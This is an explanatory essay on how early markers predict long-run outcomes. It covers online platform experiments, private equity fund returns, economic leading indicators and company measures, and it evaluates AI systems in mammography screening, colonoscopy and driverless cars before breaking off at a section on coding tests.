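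Pandora's experiment shows that such records can be badly misleading. Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of adverts with several standard methods that did not use the random assignment. The estimates exaggerated how much adverts reduced listening. They also implied that more adverts would lead fewer people to pay for the advert-free version, when in fact the experiment showed an increase. One difficulty is that advertisers buy more slots for some ages and cities than for others, and those listeners may have different habits anyway. Detailed controls for such differences did not reliably correct the estimates.

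The workshop experts therefore preferred to fit a line to past randomised experiments, relating each experiment's effect on the marker to its effect on the outcome, as medical researchers do to measure trial-level association.

Some experts were more positive about indices learned from ordinary records, and two organisations reported that these usually led to the same decisions as the long-run results. Biased weights can still do this if they rank better changes above worse ones. The experts also warned that most companies have too few long experiments to detect when such an index leads to wrong decisions.

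### False relations from shared noise

Learning from experiments has its own problem, because the short-term and long-term effects are measured on the same users. Suppose a change does nothing, but the group that receives it happens to be slightly more enthusiastic than the control group. That group will click more in the first week and visit more in the sixth month. Across hundreds of useless changes, experiments with a larger apparent effect on clicks will also have a larger apparent effect on visits.

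If V is the variance of the true effects on the marker and N is the variance of the noise in measuring them, the fitted line has a slope of

(V × true slope + N × noise slope) ÷ (V + N).

The noise slope describes how the marker and the outcome vary together across users. Suppose a change that adds one click per user also adds 0.2 later visits, but users who click once more than others make 0.8 more visits. If V and N are equal, the fitted slope is 0.5, two and a half times the true value. With four times as many users in each experiment, the noise variance N falls to a quarter of its previous value and the fitted slope falls to 0.32.

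Drug trials have the same problem, but it is worse online, where an effect of half a per cent can matter and the noise is often just as large. A company can check for it by shuffling the labels that record which users received each change. The shuffled data contain no real effects, so any relation that remains comes from noise.

One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves. The company measures the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on visits in the other. Chance differences in the two halves are independent, so the false relation disappears.

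Splitting leaves a second error, because noise in the marker flattens the line. In the example, each half has twice the noise variance of the full experiment, so the fitted slope is 0.2 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 0.07. To correct this, the company can divide two covariances, which measure how far two quantities vary together:

true slope = covariance(clicks in A, visits in B) ÷ covariance(clicks in A, clicks in B).

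The noise drops out of both covariances, leaving 0.2V ÷ V = 0.2. But with few experiments, the estimate can be very imprecise, especially if most of the changes hardly affected clicks.

Companies can also use only their largest experiments or those with the strongest effects, though unusual changes may not show the same relationship between short-term and long-term effects as ordinary ones. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) proposes that shared noise contains useful information about how candidate markers rank.

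Netflix has tried a more direct approach, estimating how well it would have done if it had followed a given rule, such as launching a change only if a marker rises significantly. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares the existing marker with a new one on 123 past tests. For each rule, the researchers estimated the total gain in the long-run measure that Netflix cares about. The new marker did better, and Netflix has since calculated it for 257 tests. Nobody needs to know why the marker works to use this approach, but future tests must resemble past ones, so the researchers chose 123 tests that they expected future ones to resemble.

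### Why one marker does not fit every change

A marker that works for one kind of change can fail for another, even on the same platform. The workshop experts gave the example of applying a marker learned from notification experiments to changes in ranking. Notifications bring people back by reminding them that the service exists, while ranking changes what they find when they arrive, so a rise in visits may last in one case but not the other.

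Teams can also exploit a marker without meaning to. Suppose past experiments show that use on day 7 predicts use on day 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, use on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer predict use on day 60 as it did before.

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, published in October, try to deal with such differences by choosing which past experiments to learn from. Their method has three steps:

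1. For a new experiment, find past experiments whose effects followed a similar pattern in the early days.
2. Among those, fit a line that relates the early effects to the later effect.
3. Use the line to predict the new experiment's later effect.

A test of the method on 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food-delivery company, used effects from the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55. To imitate real use, the test fitted the method to the oldest experiments and predicted the effects in the next 50. The predictions were more accurate than those from methods that forecast the treated and untreated groups' outcomes and then took the difference.

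The DoorDash data are also evidence against the assumptions behind an ordinary surrogate index. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the relations were linear, treatment effects should change over time in the same way as the outcomes. They did not, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. The relation also varied across past experiments. For about 77% of roughly 1,000 measurements, the 50 most similar cases followed a significantly different relation from the rest.

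Hartog and colleagues had only daily averages, so they could not compare their method with a surrogate index built from individual users' data. Their theory also assumes that each experiment is large enough for noise to be negligible. In smaller experiments, some of the method's measured accuracy may come from predicting noise, because the early and late effects are measured on the same users.

Matching on early results also can't distinguish between changes that look alike at first. Facebook's removal of quality filters raised activity in the first month, as a real improvement would have, so the method might have matched it with real improvements and predicted a lasting gain. Hartog and colleagues suggest companies could also match on other details of an experiment, such as the type of measurement, the region or the target population, but none of these would identify a change to quality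 filters.

### Treatments that continue or change

An ordinary surrogate index may estimate the wrong effect for a new ranking algorithm, because the algorithm stays in place and keeps affecting users after the test is over. A job-training programme, by contrast, ends, and researchers then study how long its effects last.

Suppose a company launches a feature that adds 10 visits a week, and half of each week's gain carries over to the next. If the company switches the feature off after a week, the gain falls to 5 in the second week. If it keeps the feature, the gain rises to 15 in the second week and then approaches 20. In ordinary records, people with 10 extra visits one week have 5 extra the next, so an index learned from those records would predict a gain of 5.

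Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, allow for this by estimating how users' behaviour in one period leads to their behaviour in the next while the treatment continues, then repeating that step into the future. They tested the method on the early part of two long experiments at WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, each with over a million users. Its bias was 59.8% smaller on average than that of two simpler forecasts, one of which assumed that the effect would stay constant. But the method still relies on a form of surrogacy, so if users' trust is falling and none of the early measurements reflects it, the forecast will miss the loss.

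Many long experiments don't test a single fixed treatment. A company may keep one group on an old design for a year while it continues to improve the new one. The final difference between the groups combines the effects of dozens of changes made at different times, and it is hard to tell which of them helped. Recommendation algorithms also change without any new code, because they keep learning from users' behaviour.

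### What platform evidence leaves out

Outsiders can check very little of this evidence. Pandora let its researchers publish only relative figures for listening, and only if they did not discuss what the results meant for company policy. Several of the workshop's conclusions rest on what employees said about experiments they could not describe in public. The sources also overlap, since Cunningham wrote the essay on engagement and is an author of both workshop papers.

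Companies usually stop ordinary tests early if the effects are very large, good or bad, and reserve the longest holdouts for their most important changes. The experiments that run long are therefore not a random sample, and companies know little about the long-run effects of changes that looked bad at first, including any that would have recovered as YouTube's did. Short tests also overrepresent frequent users. Someone who opens an app every two months will probably not appear in a two-week test, but may still react to the change.

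During a long holdout, the company has to maintain the old version, and some users miss out on a better service. Meta says it exempts a small amount of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to measure what enforcement achieves. Some users may see harmful posts as a result.

The outcome in nearly all these experiments is something the company wants, such as daily use, watch time or revenue. Cunningham notes that removing clickbait often helps a platform keep its users, but removing abuse or extreme political content often makes users less likely to stay. A marker that perfectly predicted long-run use could therefore favour content that harms people. Companies survey users about satisfaction and well-being, but Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues found that changes in ranking seldom affect the answers enough for a typical experiment to detect.

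## Early returns and leading indicators in investment

An online company can compare thousands of short experiments with long ones, but an investor sees only one set of returns from each fund manager. Luck plays a large part in those returns, and the investor can't rerun the past decade to separate it from skill. In private funds, the managers themselves also supply many of the early figures.

### How long it takes to verify skill

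Suppose a manager beats the stock market by 2 percentage points a year on average, and this margin has a standard deviation of 4 points from year to year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the information ratio, here 0.5. After several years, the standard error of the average margin is 4 ÷ √years. The t-statistic is the average margin divided by its standard error, so its expected value is

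t = information ratio × √years.

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they rule out luck. This manager's expected t-statistic reaches 2 after (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16 years, and half of all managers with the same skill would still fall short at that point.

| Information ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 129 |
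| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |

Looking at returns more often does not shorten the wait, because more frequent data do not improve estimates of expected returns (Korteweg and Sørensen, 2017, *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*). Monthly data provide twelve times as many observations, but the average monthly margin is only a twelfth of the yearly one, and the two changes cancel out. The calculation also assumes that the manager's skill stays the same for 16 years, although staff leave and competitors copy successful strategies.

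Investors also choose among many managers, and some will have good records by luck. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 managers have an information ratio of 0.5 and the rest have no skill. After five years, about 19 of the skilled managers and 20 of the unskilled ones will have a t-statistic above 2. An investor who picks from this group has roughly an even chance of choosing a skilled manager, compared with one in ten when picking at random from all 1,000. But a t-statistic above 2 is not proof that a particular manager is skilled, and about 81 of the 100 skilled managers will not have reached that threshold.

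### Returns before a fund is finished

The problem is worse in private equity, where firms raise money from pension funds and other large investors to buy stakes in companies not listed on the stock market. Buyout funds usually take control of established companies, and venture capital funds back young ones. A fund typically lasts about ten years, and investors can't be sure of its return until the manager has sold the companies. Until then, the reported return combines the cash already paid out with the manager's valuation of the fund's remaining holdings.

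Fees make nearly every private equity fund look bad at first. Suppose investors commit $100 million and the manager charges 2% of that each year. In the first year, the manager buys one company for $10 million and collects $2 million in fees. Investors have paid in $12 million and own something valued at $10 million, a 17% loss that doesn't reflect the manager's skill. The return usually recovers as the companies grow and the manager sells them, a pattern called the J-curve. Investors allow for it by ranking each fund against others that started in the same year.

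Private equity managers need a new fund every three to six years to stay in business, so they can't wait for a fund's final result before raising more money. In *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity*, Barber and Yasuda (2015) measured how much interim performance matters to fundraising, using 425 buyout and 450 venture funds that US managers raised between 1993 and 2009. Buyout managers whose current fund ranked in the top quarter raised their next fund at 5.7 times the rate of those in the bottom quarter. The ratio for venture managers was 4.5. An earlier top-quarter fund mattered much less, multiplying the rate for buyout managers by only 1.7.

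Investors gave more weight to early returns backed by sales of investments than to those based mostly on valuations. Among small, new buyout managers with no earlier top-quarter fund, a top-quarter ranking multiplied the fundraising rate by 12.8 if the fund had already sold a relatively large share of its investments, and by 4.4 if the ranking was based mostly on valuations.

### What the early record predicts

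Investors care about the current fund's ranking mainly because they expect it to predict the next fund's. Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, tested this with 2,337 US funds that started between 1984 and 2015. They had the previous fund's record for 507 buyout funds and 765 venture funds. They ranked each previous fund twice, once by its performance as of the end of 2020 and once by the performance investors could have seen when the manager was raising the next fund.

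| Next fund reached the top quarter after a top-quarter fund | Ranked by final or latest performance | Ranked at fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| Buyout, all years | 35.4% | 26.5% |
| Buyout, after 2000 | 33.6% | 24.0% |
| Venture, all years | 45.1% | 33.5% |
| Venture, after 2000 | 44.4% | 30.4% |

If past ranking had no predictive value, about 25% would reach the top quarter. Buyout managers therefore do differ in lasting ways, but investors could hardly use the difference when they had to decide whether to invest. For buyout funds after 2000, the previous fund's ranking at the time of fundraising had no detectable relation to the next fund's result.

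A buyout fund's ranking at fundraising only weakly predicts the ranking of the manager's next fund, because the early ranking has to predict the current fund's final ranking, which in turn has to predict the next fund's. Only 54% of buyout funds in the top quarter at fundraising finished there. Managers whose fund finished in the top quarter repeated that result with their next fund 35% of the time, and other managers reached the top quarter about 20% of the time. These figures imply that managers in the top quarter at fundraising would reach it with their next fund about 28% of the time (0.54 × 35% + 0.46 × 20%), close to the 26.5% that Harris and colleagues observed.

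In venture capital, by contrast, funds returned 1.81 times as much as the same money would have in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, if their predecessor ranked in the top quarter at fundraising. If the predecessor ranked in the bottom quarter, the figure was 1.01. The gap was smaller for funds after 2000, at 1.37 against 1.05. Investors who insisted on a record would still have missed managers' first venture funds, which averaged 1.45 in that period.

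The study's "final" performance figures depend partly on managers' valuations. For funds started in 2015, these valuations made up 75% of the total value of buyout funds and 87% of that of venture funds. Harris and colleagues got similar results when they left out funds started after 2012, so the unfinished funds probably don't explain the pattern.

Managers seldom raise another fund when the current one looks poor, because they don't try or don't succeed, and this leaves a larger gap in the data. After 2000, only 10% of buyout funds with a known predecessor followed one that ranked in the bottom quarter at the time of fundraising. Nobody knows how the missing funds would have performed. Early returns may be better at identifying very bad managers than the study suggests, because those managers often drop out before another fund's results could confirm that they are bad.

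### Good timing or inflated valuations

Managers may exaggerate valuations while raising money, which would be another reason early returns are a poor marker of final returns. Barber and Yasuda found that a buyout fund's ranking peaked at about 7 percentile points above its lifetime average, three quarters before its manager finished raising the next fund. A venture fund's ranking peaked at about 6 points above its average, as fundraising ended.

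Managers usually value companies cautiously until they sell them. For each dollar paid out, a buyout fund's reported value fell by only 76 cents on average, and a venture fund's by 44 cents. A venture manager who sells a company for $10 million may therefore have valued it at only $4.4 million, and the sale immediately adds $5.6 million to the fund's reported gains. A manager who raises money just after a good sale would show a peak in reported performance without having exaggerated any valuations.

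Some of the evidence is harder to explain that way. Small, new managers who had sold few companies also showed a peak, and they cut their valuations more often and by more after fundraising. An investor who bought into a small, new manager's buyout fund at its reported value during fundraising would have received about 11 cents less per dollar than usual. The shortfall across all buyout managers was 5 cents, which could be due to chance. Barber and Yasuda found no clear shortfall for venture funds.

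Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2016), in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, followed 2,071 funds and found more reassuring results. Managers who raised another fund kept beating the stock market afterwards, though by less. The pattern that suggests manipulation, a rise in returns followed by a reversal, appeared among managers who never raised another fund. Funds whose performance later dropped were roughly 8 to 12 percentage points less likely to have a successor. Brown and colleagues infer that investors see through exaggeration, and that the best managers understate their valuations to protect their reputations.

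Their data fit that explanation, but they also fit others. A manager who fails to raise money may lose staff, and the old fund may do worse as a result even if its valuations were honest. Investors may also have turned the manager down because they knew a company in the fund was in trouble. Since the records contain no dates for unsuccessful fundraising campaigns, Brown and colleagues had to assume that each took place about three years before the fund's last report. They argue that tests like Barber and Yasuda's can indicate manipulation where there is none, because errors in measuring returns are related to the fund's cash flows and to the stock market.

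An analysis of individual deals, summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019), found no inflated valuations. It attributes high early returns to managers investing slowly at first and then being under pressure to spend the rest of their money before raising a new fund. Together, the studies suggest that exaggeration happens mostly among managers with little reputation to lose. For investors, it is probably a smaller problem than the ordinary unreliability of an unfinished record. Some of the researchers have ties to the industry, however. Steven Kaplan, who worked on both the persistence study and the manipulation study, has consulted for private equity managers and investors, and one of his co-authors on the persistence study works for a private equity firm.

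### Separating skill from luck

Korteweg and Sørensen avoided interim valuations by studying only funds that had sold all their investments. Their sample had 1,924 funds from 831 firms, started between 1969 and 2001. The researchers divided the variation in returns into three parts: lasting differences between firms, conditions shared by a firm's funds when they overlap in time, and luck specific to each fund.

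Lasting differences between firms are large, with a firm at the boundary of the top quarter expected to return 7 to 8 percentage points a year more, after fees, than one at the boundary of the bottom quarter. But luck has a much larger effect. For venture funds, lasting differences accounted for 3.5% of the total variance (0.243 of 6.933). Overlap between a firm's funds also makes the firm look more consistent than it is, since two funds that hold shares through the same boom will both do well. This overlap accounted for about 44% of the apparent link between one fund and the next.

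Among firms with five finished funds, a venture firm with top-quarter average returns has a 37% chance of really belonging in the top quarter, and a buyout firm has a 47% chance, compared with 25% for a firm picked at random. Korteweg and Sørensen estimate that identifying a top venture firm with reasonable certainty takes 25 or more past funds. Raising that many would take at least 75 years at one fund every three years, and the typical firm in their data had raised one fund.

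Harris and colleagues found that early venture returns were still useful. Their finding and these results can both be right, because the average of a large group can be predictable even when its members are not. An investor who spreads money over fifty venture funds with good predecessors may do better than average without being able to tell which managers are skilled. Overlap may also explain part of the link in venture capital. When Harris and colleagues used the fund before the previous one to check this, the link weakened but did not disappear.

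Some investors seem to pick managers well. *Measuring Institutional Investors' Skill from Their Investments in Private Equity* found that investors' results varied more than they would have if funds had been assigned at random. Those investors may know things that past returns don't reveal, such as which partner found the best deals. Or they may simply have access to funds that turn others away.

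### When early success changes later results

A fund's early record can also affect its later results, because people act on it. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2020) found that each additional IPO among a venture firm's first ten investments predicted an IPO rate up to 8% higher among its later ones. The successful firms had mostly invested in the right places at the right times, but they did not keep doing so. Early success seemed instead to improve their access to good deals.

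If that is correct, a lucky start can lead to years of good returns, much as a surgeon's report can affect a patient's survival by changing the treatment. Early returns then predict later ones even though they don't measure skill. This may not matter to an investor who only wants high returns, but one who copies the firm's methods will be disappointed.

Successful venture firms also tend to raise larger funds, which may reduce their returns. Harris and colleagues estimate that before 2001, funds more than 50% larger than the firm's previous fund had market-adjusted returns about 22% lower. The pattern did not appear after 2000. Separating the effect of size from the reasons firms grew would require giving randomly chosen firms more money than they would otherwise have raised, and investors are unwilling to do that with pension savings.

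### How the US leading index works

Investors and companies also try to anticipate the whole economy. The best-known US tool is the Leading Economic Index of the Conference Board, a business research group. It combines ten monthly measurements:

- factory working hours and new claims for unemployment benefit;
- three measures of new orders to manufacturers;
- permits to build homes;
- share prices, credit conditions and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates;
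- consumers' expectations for the economy.

Measurements that normally fluctuate more get less weight. Suppose an index combines only share prices, which typically move by 4% a month, and working hours, which typically move by 0.4%. Their weights are proportional to 1 ÷ 4 and 1 ÷ 0.4, or about 9% and 91%. A typical month's move in either then changes the index by the same amount, about 0.36%.

This stops share prices from dominating the other measurements. The Conference Board chose the ten measurements because they had tended to turn before the economy did, but unlike in a surrogate index, a measurement gets no extra weight for predicting the outcome well.

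The early figures also change. In its May 2026 release, the Conference Board (2026) put the index for April at 97.4. A month later, the Conference Board (2026) reported 99.3 for May after a rise of 0.1%, which implies about 99.2 for April. The reported change over the previous year was almost the same in both releases, so most of the revision must have affected older figures too. Comparing May's 99.3 with the original 97.4 would therefore suggest a monthly rise of about 2% instead of 0.1%.

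### The recession that did not arrive

Long-term interest rates are normally higher than short-term ones. The yield curve inverts when long-term rates fall below short-term rates, usually because investors expect the central bank to cut rates as the economy weakens. In 2018 Michael Bauer and Thomas Mertens, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reported that an inversion had preceded each of the nine US recessions since 1955 by six months to two years, with one false alarm in the mid-1960s.

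That record is remarkable, but nine recessions is a small sample. An indicator that catches only 72% of recessions would still catch nine in a row about one time in twenty. The curve inverted again in 2019, before the recession of 2020, but this apparent success was partly luck, because bond investors had not foreseen the pandemic that caused the recession.

The curve inverted again in 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years. The Conference Board's leading index also fell, and its annual growth rate stayed near −8% through most of 2023, according to the Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in November*. The Board forecast a recession, later pushed back the expected date, and in February 2024 said the index no longer signalled one. The economy grew by almost 3% in both 2023 and 2024. In November 2023, while the leading index was still falling, all four measures in the Board's index of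 current activity rose.

The two warnings were less independent than they looked. The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates is one of the index's ten parts, and it enters as a level, so an inverted yield curve lowers the index every month it lasts. Four of the other parts come from manufacturing, which was weak after the pandemic while spending on services grew. Many households and companies had also fixed their borrowing costs at low rates, so higher rates hurt them less than in the past. The comparability assumption behind surrogate indices had failed, and economists could explain why only afterwards.

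The gap between ten-year and three-month rates turned negative just before the end of October 2022. Between the end of that month and the end of 2024, the S&P 500 rose by about 52%, before dividends. An investor who had acted on the warning by selling shares to wait for the recession would have missed that gain.

The index continued to signal weakness. Early in 2026 the Conference Board warned that growth would slow that year, even though the economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025, as CME Group reported. The index rose slightly in May 2026, but only because of its financial components, mainly share prices and the interest-rate spread. It did not change in September, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Unchanged In September* (2026).

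Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was again fast, at an annual rate of 4.2%, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026). But consumer spending was flat over the latest two months, and employment had not kept up with output. The growth figure itself took time to settle, and was 0.9 points higher than the first estimate. The committee that dates US recessions is slower still, and took a year to announce that one had begun in December 2007.

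Historical data can show how often a recession followed a yield curve inversion, but not what would have happened if nobody had paid attention to the inversion. If the warning leads the central bank to cut interest rates and the recession never comes, the inversion counts as a false alarm even though it was useful. Economists have only one economy to observe at a time, so they can't withhold the warning from a control group.

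### Customer satisfaction and other company measures

Companies use measures such as customer satisfaction, staff turnover and product defects as leading indicators of their own profits. The accounting researchers Christopher Ittner and David Larcker tested customer satisfaction as a leading indicator in 1998, using data on about 2,500 business customers of a telecommunications company, 73 branches of a bank and a range of large firms. More satisfied customers tended to stay and spend more later, but the researchers reported only modest support for the indicator.

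Few companies check whether their non-financial measures lead to profit. Ittner and Larcker surveyed 157 companies for a 2003 article in *Harvard Business Review* and found that only 23% had consistently worked out how these measures should lead to profit and then tested whether they did. Those companies had a return on assets about 3 percentage points higher than the rest. This does not prove that testing raises returns, because profitable companies can more easily afford analysts, and well-run companies may both test their measures and earn more for other reasons.

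The untested assumptions were sometimes wrong. One fast-food chain tried to reduce staff turnover in general, then found that restaurants with similar turnover had very different profits and that keeping supervisors was what mattered. A telecommunications company aimed for complete satisfaction, although its fully satisfied customers spent no more than those who were 80% satisfied. Both measures were somewhat related to profit, but managers were paying for improvements that didn't increase it.

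Making an indicator a target can also break its connection to the outcome it is meant to predict. Wells Fargo, a large US bank, treated the number of products each customer held as a sign of a strong relationship, and put its staff under heavy pressure to raise that number. Employees opened perhaps as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million. Holding several accounts may well be a sign of loyalty when customers choose to open them, but an account opened without their knowledge gives them a reason to leave.

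A company needs a randomised experiment to find out whether improving a measure raises profit, and such an experiment is easier to run in a chain of shops than in an economy or a venture fund. Guido Friebel, Matthias Heinz and Nikolay Zubanov ran one with a large retail chain, whose chief executive asked the managers of randomly chosen shops to reduce the number of staff who quit. Resignations fell by a fifth to a quarter for nine months, but sales did not rise. The managers had spent more time on their staff and less on customers.

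## AI systems judged or trained on early signals

AI systems usually get their first evaluations within minutes or days, while the results that matter take longer. Researchers have compared early signals with later or fuller results for the ranking algorithms of online platforms and for AI systems that help read mammograms, drive cars, write software and advise customers.

### Cancers found at screening

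In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a system in which software sends each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marks suspicious areas for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or the standard double reading.

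The first results were counts of the cancers radiologists found. Finding more cancers is only a marker of benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding those is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to needless treatment. Interval cancers are a better measure of what screening missed, but counting them takes much longer because doctors diagnose them after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one.

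| Analysis | Measure, per 1,000 women | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first 80,033 women | Cancers found at screening | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| 2025, all women | Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 2026, all women | Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews all three analyses. The software cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and in the first analysis 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. The later result did not contradict the early one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) set out to rule out a rise in interval cancers of 20% or more. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the system narrowly passed. The apparent 12% fall could easily be due to chance.

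The early marker made the gain look larger than the later one did. Radiologists using the software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the group had only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, or about one fewer for every seven extra cancers found. The other six would presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble. Finding a cancer two years sooner may save a life, but not if the cancer is harmless, and the trial cannot yet show how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

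In the trial, sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. This difference doesn't settle the question either, because overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity. Researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those and the interval cancers. If all 1.4 extra cancers had been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%.

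*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, says that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel takes as a sign of real benefit. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds in the AI group, though the differences could be due to chance: 38 against 48 were larger than two centimetres, and 43 against 59 were not of the slowest-growing type.

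Nobody knows whether the software prevents deaths. None of the three analyses measured them, and the trial is probably too small to detect a difference. The two groups had about 780 cancers of both kinds in total. If a fifth of those women eventually died of the disease, there would be about 156 deaths. By the formula for survival trials used earlier, that would give an 80% chance of detecting a 36% fall in deaths, which is far more than anyone expects from a better reading of the same images. Researchers could instead check whether the AI group has fewer cancers at later screenings, which would suggest that the software had found them early. This comparison works only if clinics screen both groups in the same way from then on.

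Trials of AI in colonoscopy also lack long-term outcomes. The software points out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors using it found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. The gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than a centimetre, which are the least likely to turn into cancer soon. Neither this trial nor a second one, with 1,058 patients, measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

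These trials also measure doctors only while the software is running. In another study, after doctors began using such software routinely, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28.4% before its introduction. The study compared two periods without randomising, so something else may have caused the drop. But if using the software made doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, a trial that compares assisted and unassisted examinations over a few months would miss the effect.

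A model's own accuracy is an even earlier marker, but it can be a poor guide to how well doctors do with the model's help. In a randomised trial with written cases, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning on its own. Doctors with access to it scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it.

### Injury crashes and deaths on the road

A death on the road is a rare event, so companies and regulators judge driverless cars by more frequent ones. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, worked out how long it would take to judge the cars by deaths alone. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same rate r, the chance that it would cover n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when

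n = 3.0 ÷ r = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars were 20% better, with an 80% chance of success, would take the same fleet 11 billion miles and about 500 years. Reported injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so the same comparison based on injuries would take 161 million miles.

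The driverless taxi company Waymo has passed that last figure. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in five US urban areas. Waymo compares its crash count with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of those cities.

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
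| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| All types | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |

An independent study found a similar result over fewer miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research body funded by US insurers, reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles up to 2024. The researchers had to judge which of Waymo's minor collisions an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They could not calculate rates for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

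Injury crashes can stand in for deaths only if the two fall together, but driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the injury crashes expected with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which uses federal crash reports from every company that files them, also finds a different mix. Rear-end collisions are seldom fatal, so in this respect the injury figures probably understate the safety gain.

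Other differences could make the cars look safer than they are. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, who suspects that taxi passengers wear seat belts less often, so a given crash may be more likely to kill them. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University points out that Waymo's cars are empty for about half the miles they drive in California, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated, with or without passengers aboard, also fell by 82%, which answers most of Koopman's point but not Liu's.

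Crashes that cause a serious injury or a death are a closer marker. Waymo reports 95% fewer of them than human drivers would have had, which works out to three instead of 58. If the human figure is right, the true reduction would be at least 85%, even allowing for chance in so small a count. But with only three crashes, a small change in the rules for counting them could matter. Waymo confirms these cases from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get a report.

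A dispute in July 2026 depended on counts this small. A report from Hunter College in New York concluded that Waymo's cars were in serious or fatal crashes at 1.5 times the rate of the city's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objects that a third of the statistical case came from one crash in San Francisco. A Tesla going 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light and killed someone in one of them, and that car then bumped an empty Waymo. Counting every crash regardless of blame avoids arguments about fault, but with so few cases, the result can depend on other people's driving. The report does fairly question Waymo's choice of comparison. Waymo compares itself with all drivers, including drunk ones, but a city deciding whether to replace professional drivers would want to know how Waymo compares with them.

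Waymo's cars have still been in too few fatal crashes to show much about their death rate. Zipper counted two in the first 127 million miles, neither of them Waymo's fault. That rate is higher than the American average of one death per 80 million miles, but by the usual calculation for rare events, two crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 85% below that average to more than four times it. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately, and Koopman has estimated that it will need about 2 billion. RAND's formula gives a similar figure of about 1.1 billion miles to prove that a car has half the human death rate. Waymo's cars now cover millions of miles a week, so driving that far would take years, rather than the centuries Kalra and Paddock expected for a fleet of 100 cars.

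Even a good marker covers only the conditions in which it was measured. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too little, and none of its cities gets much snow. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways after repeated incidents at construction zones. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The regulators relied on how the cars behaved around closed lanes, which is an earlier marker than crashes, and they could not use 271 million miles of data from city streets to check whether they were right.

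Software updates raise a similar problem. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update, because different software drove the earlier miles. Waymo pools all its versions and says that splitting the data would leave too little to analyse. Both are right. Under Koopman's rule, no version would ever collect enough miles to judge its effect on deaths.

### Code that passes tests

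Programmers check new code with automated tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. Companies have long graded AI coding systems with such tests because they take only minutes. But a change becomes part of a real project only if the project's maintainers accept, or merge, it.

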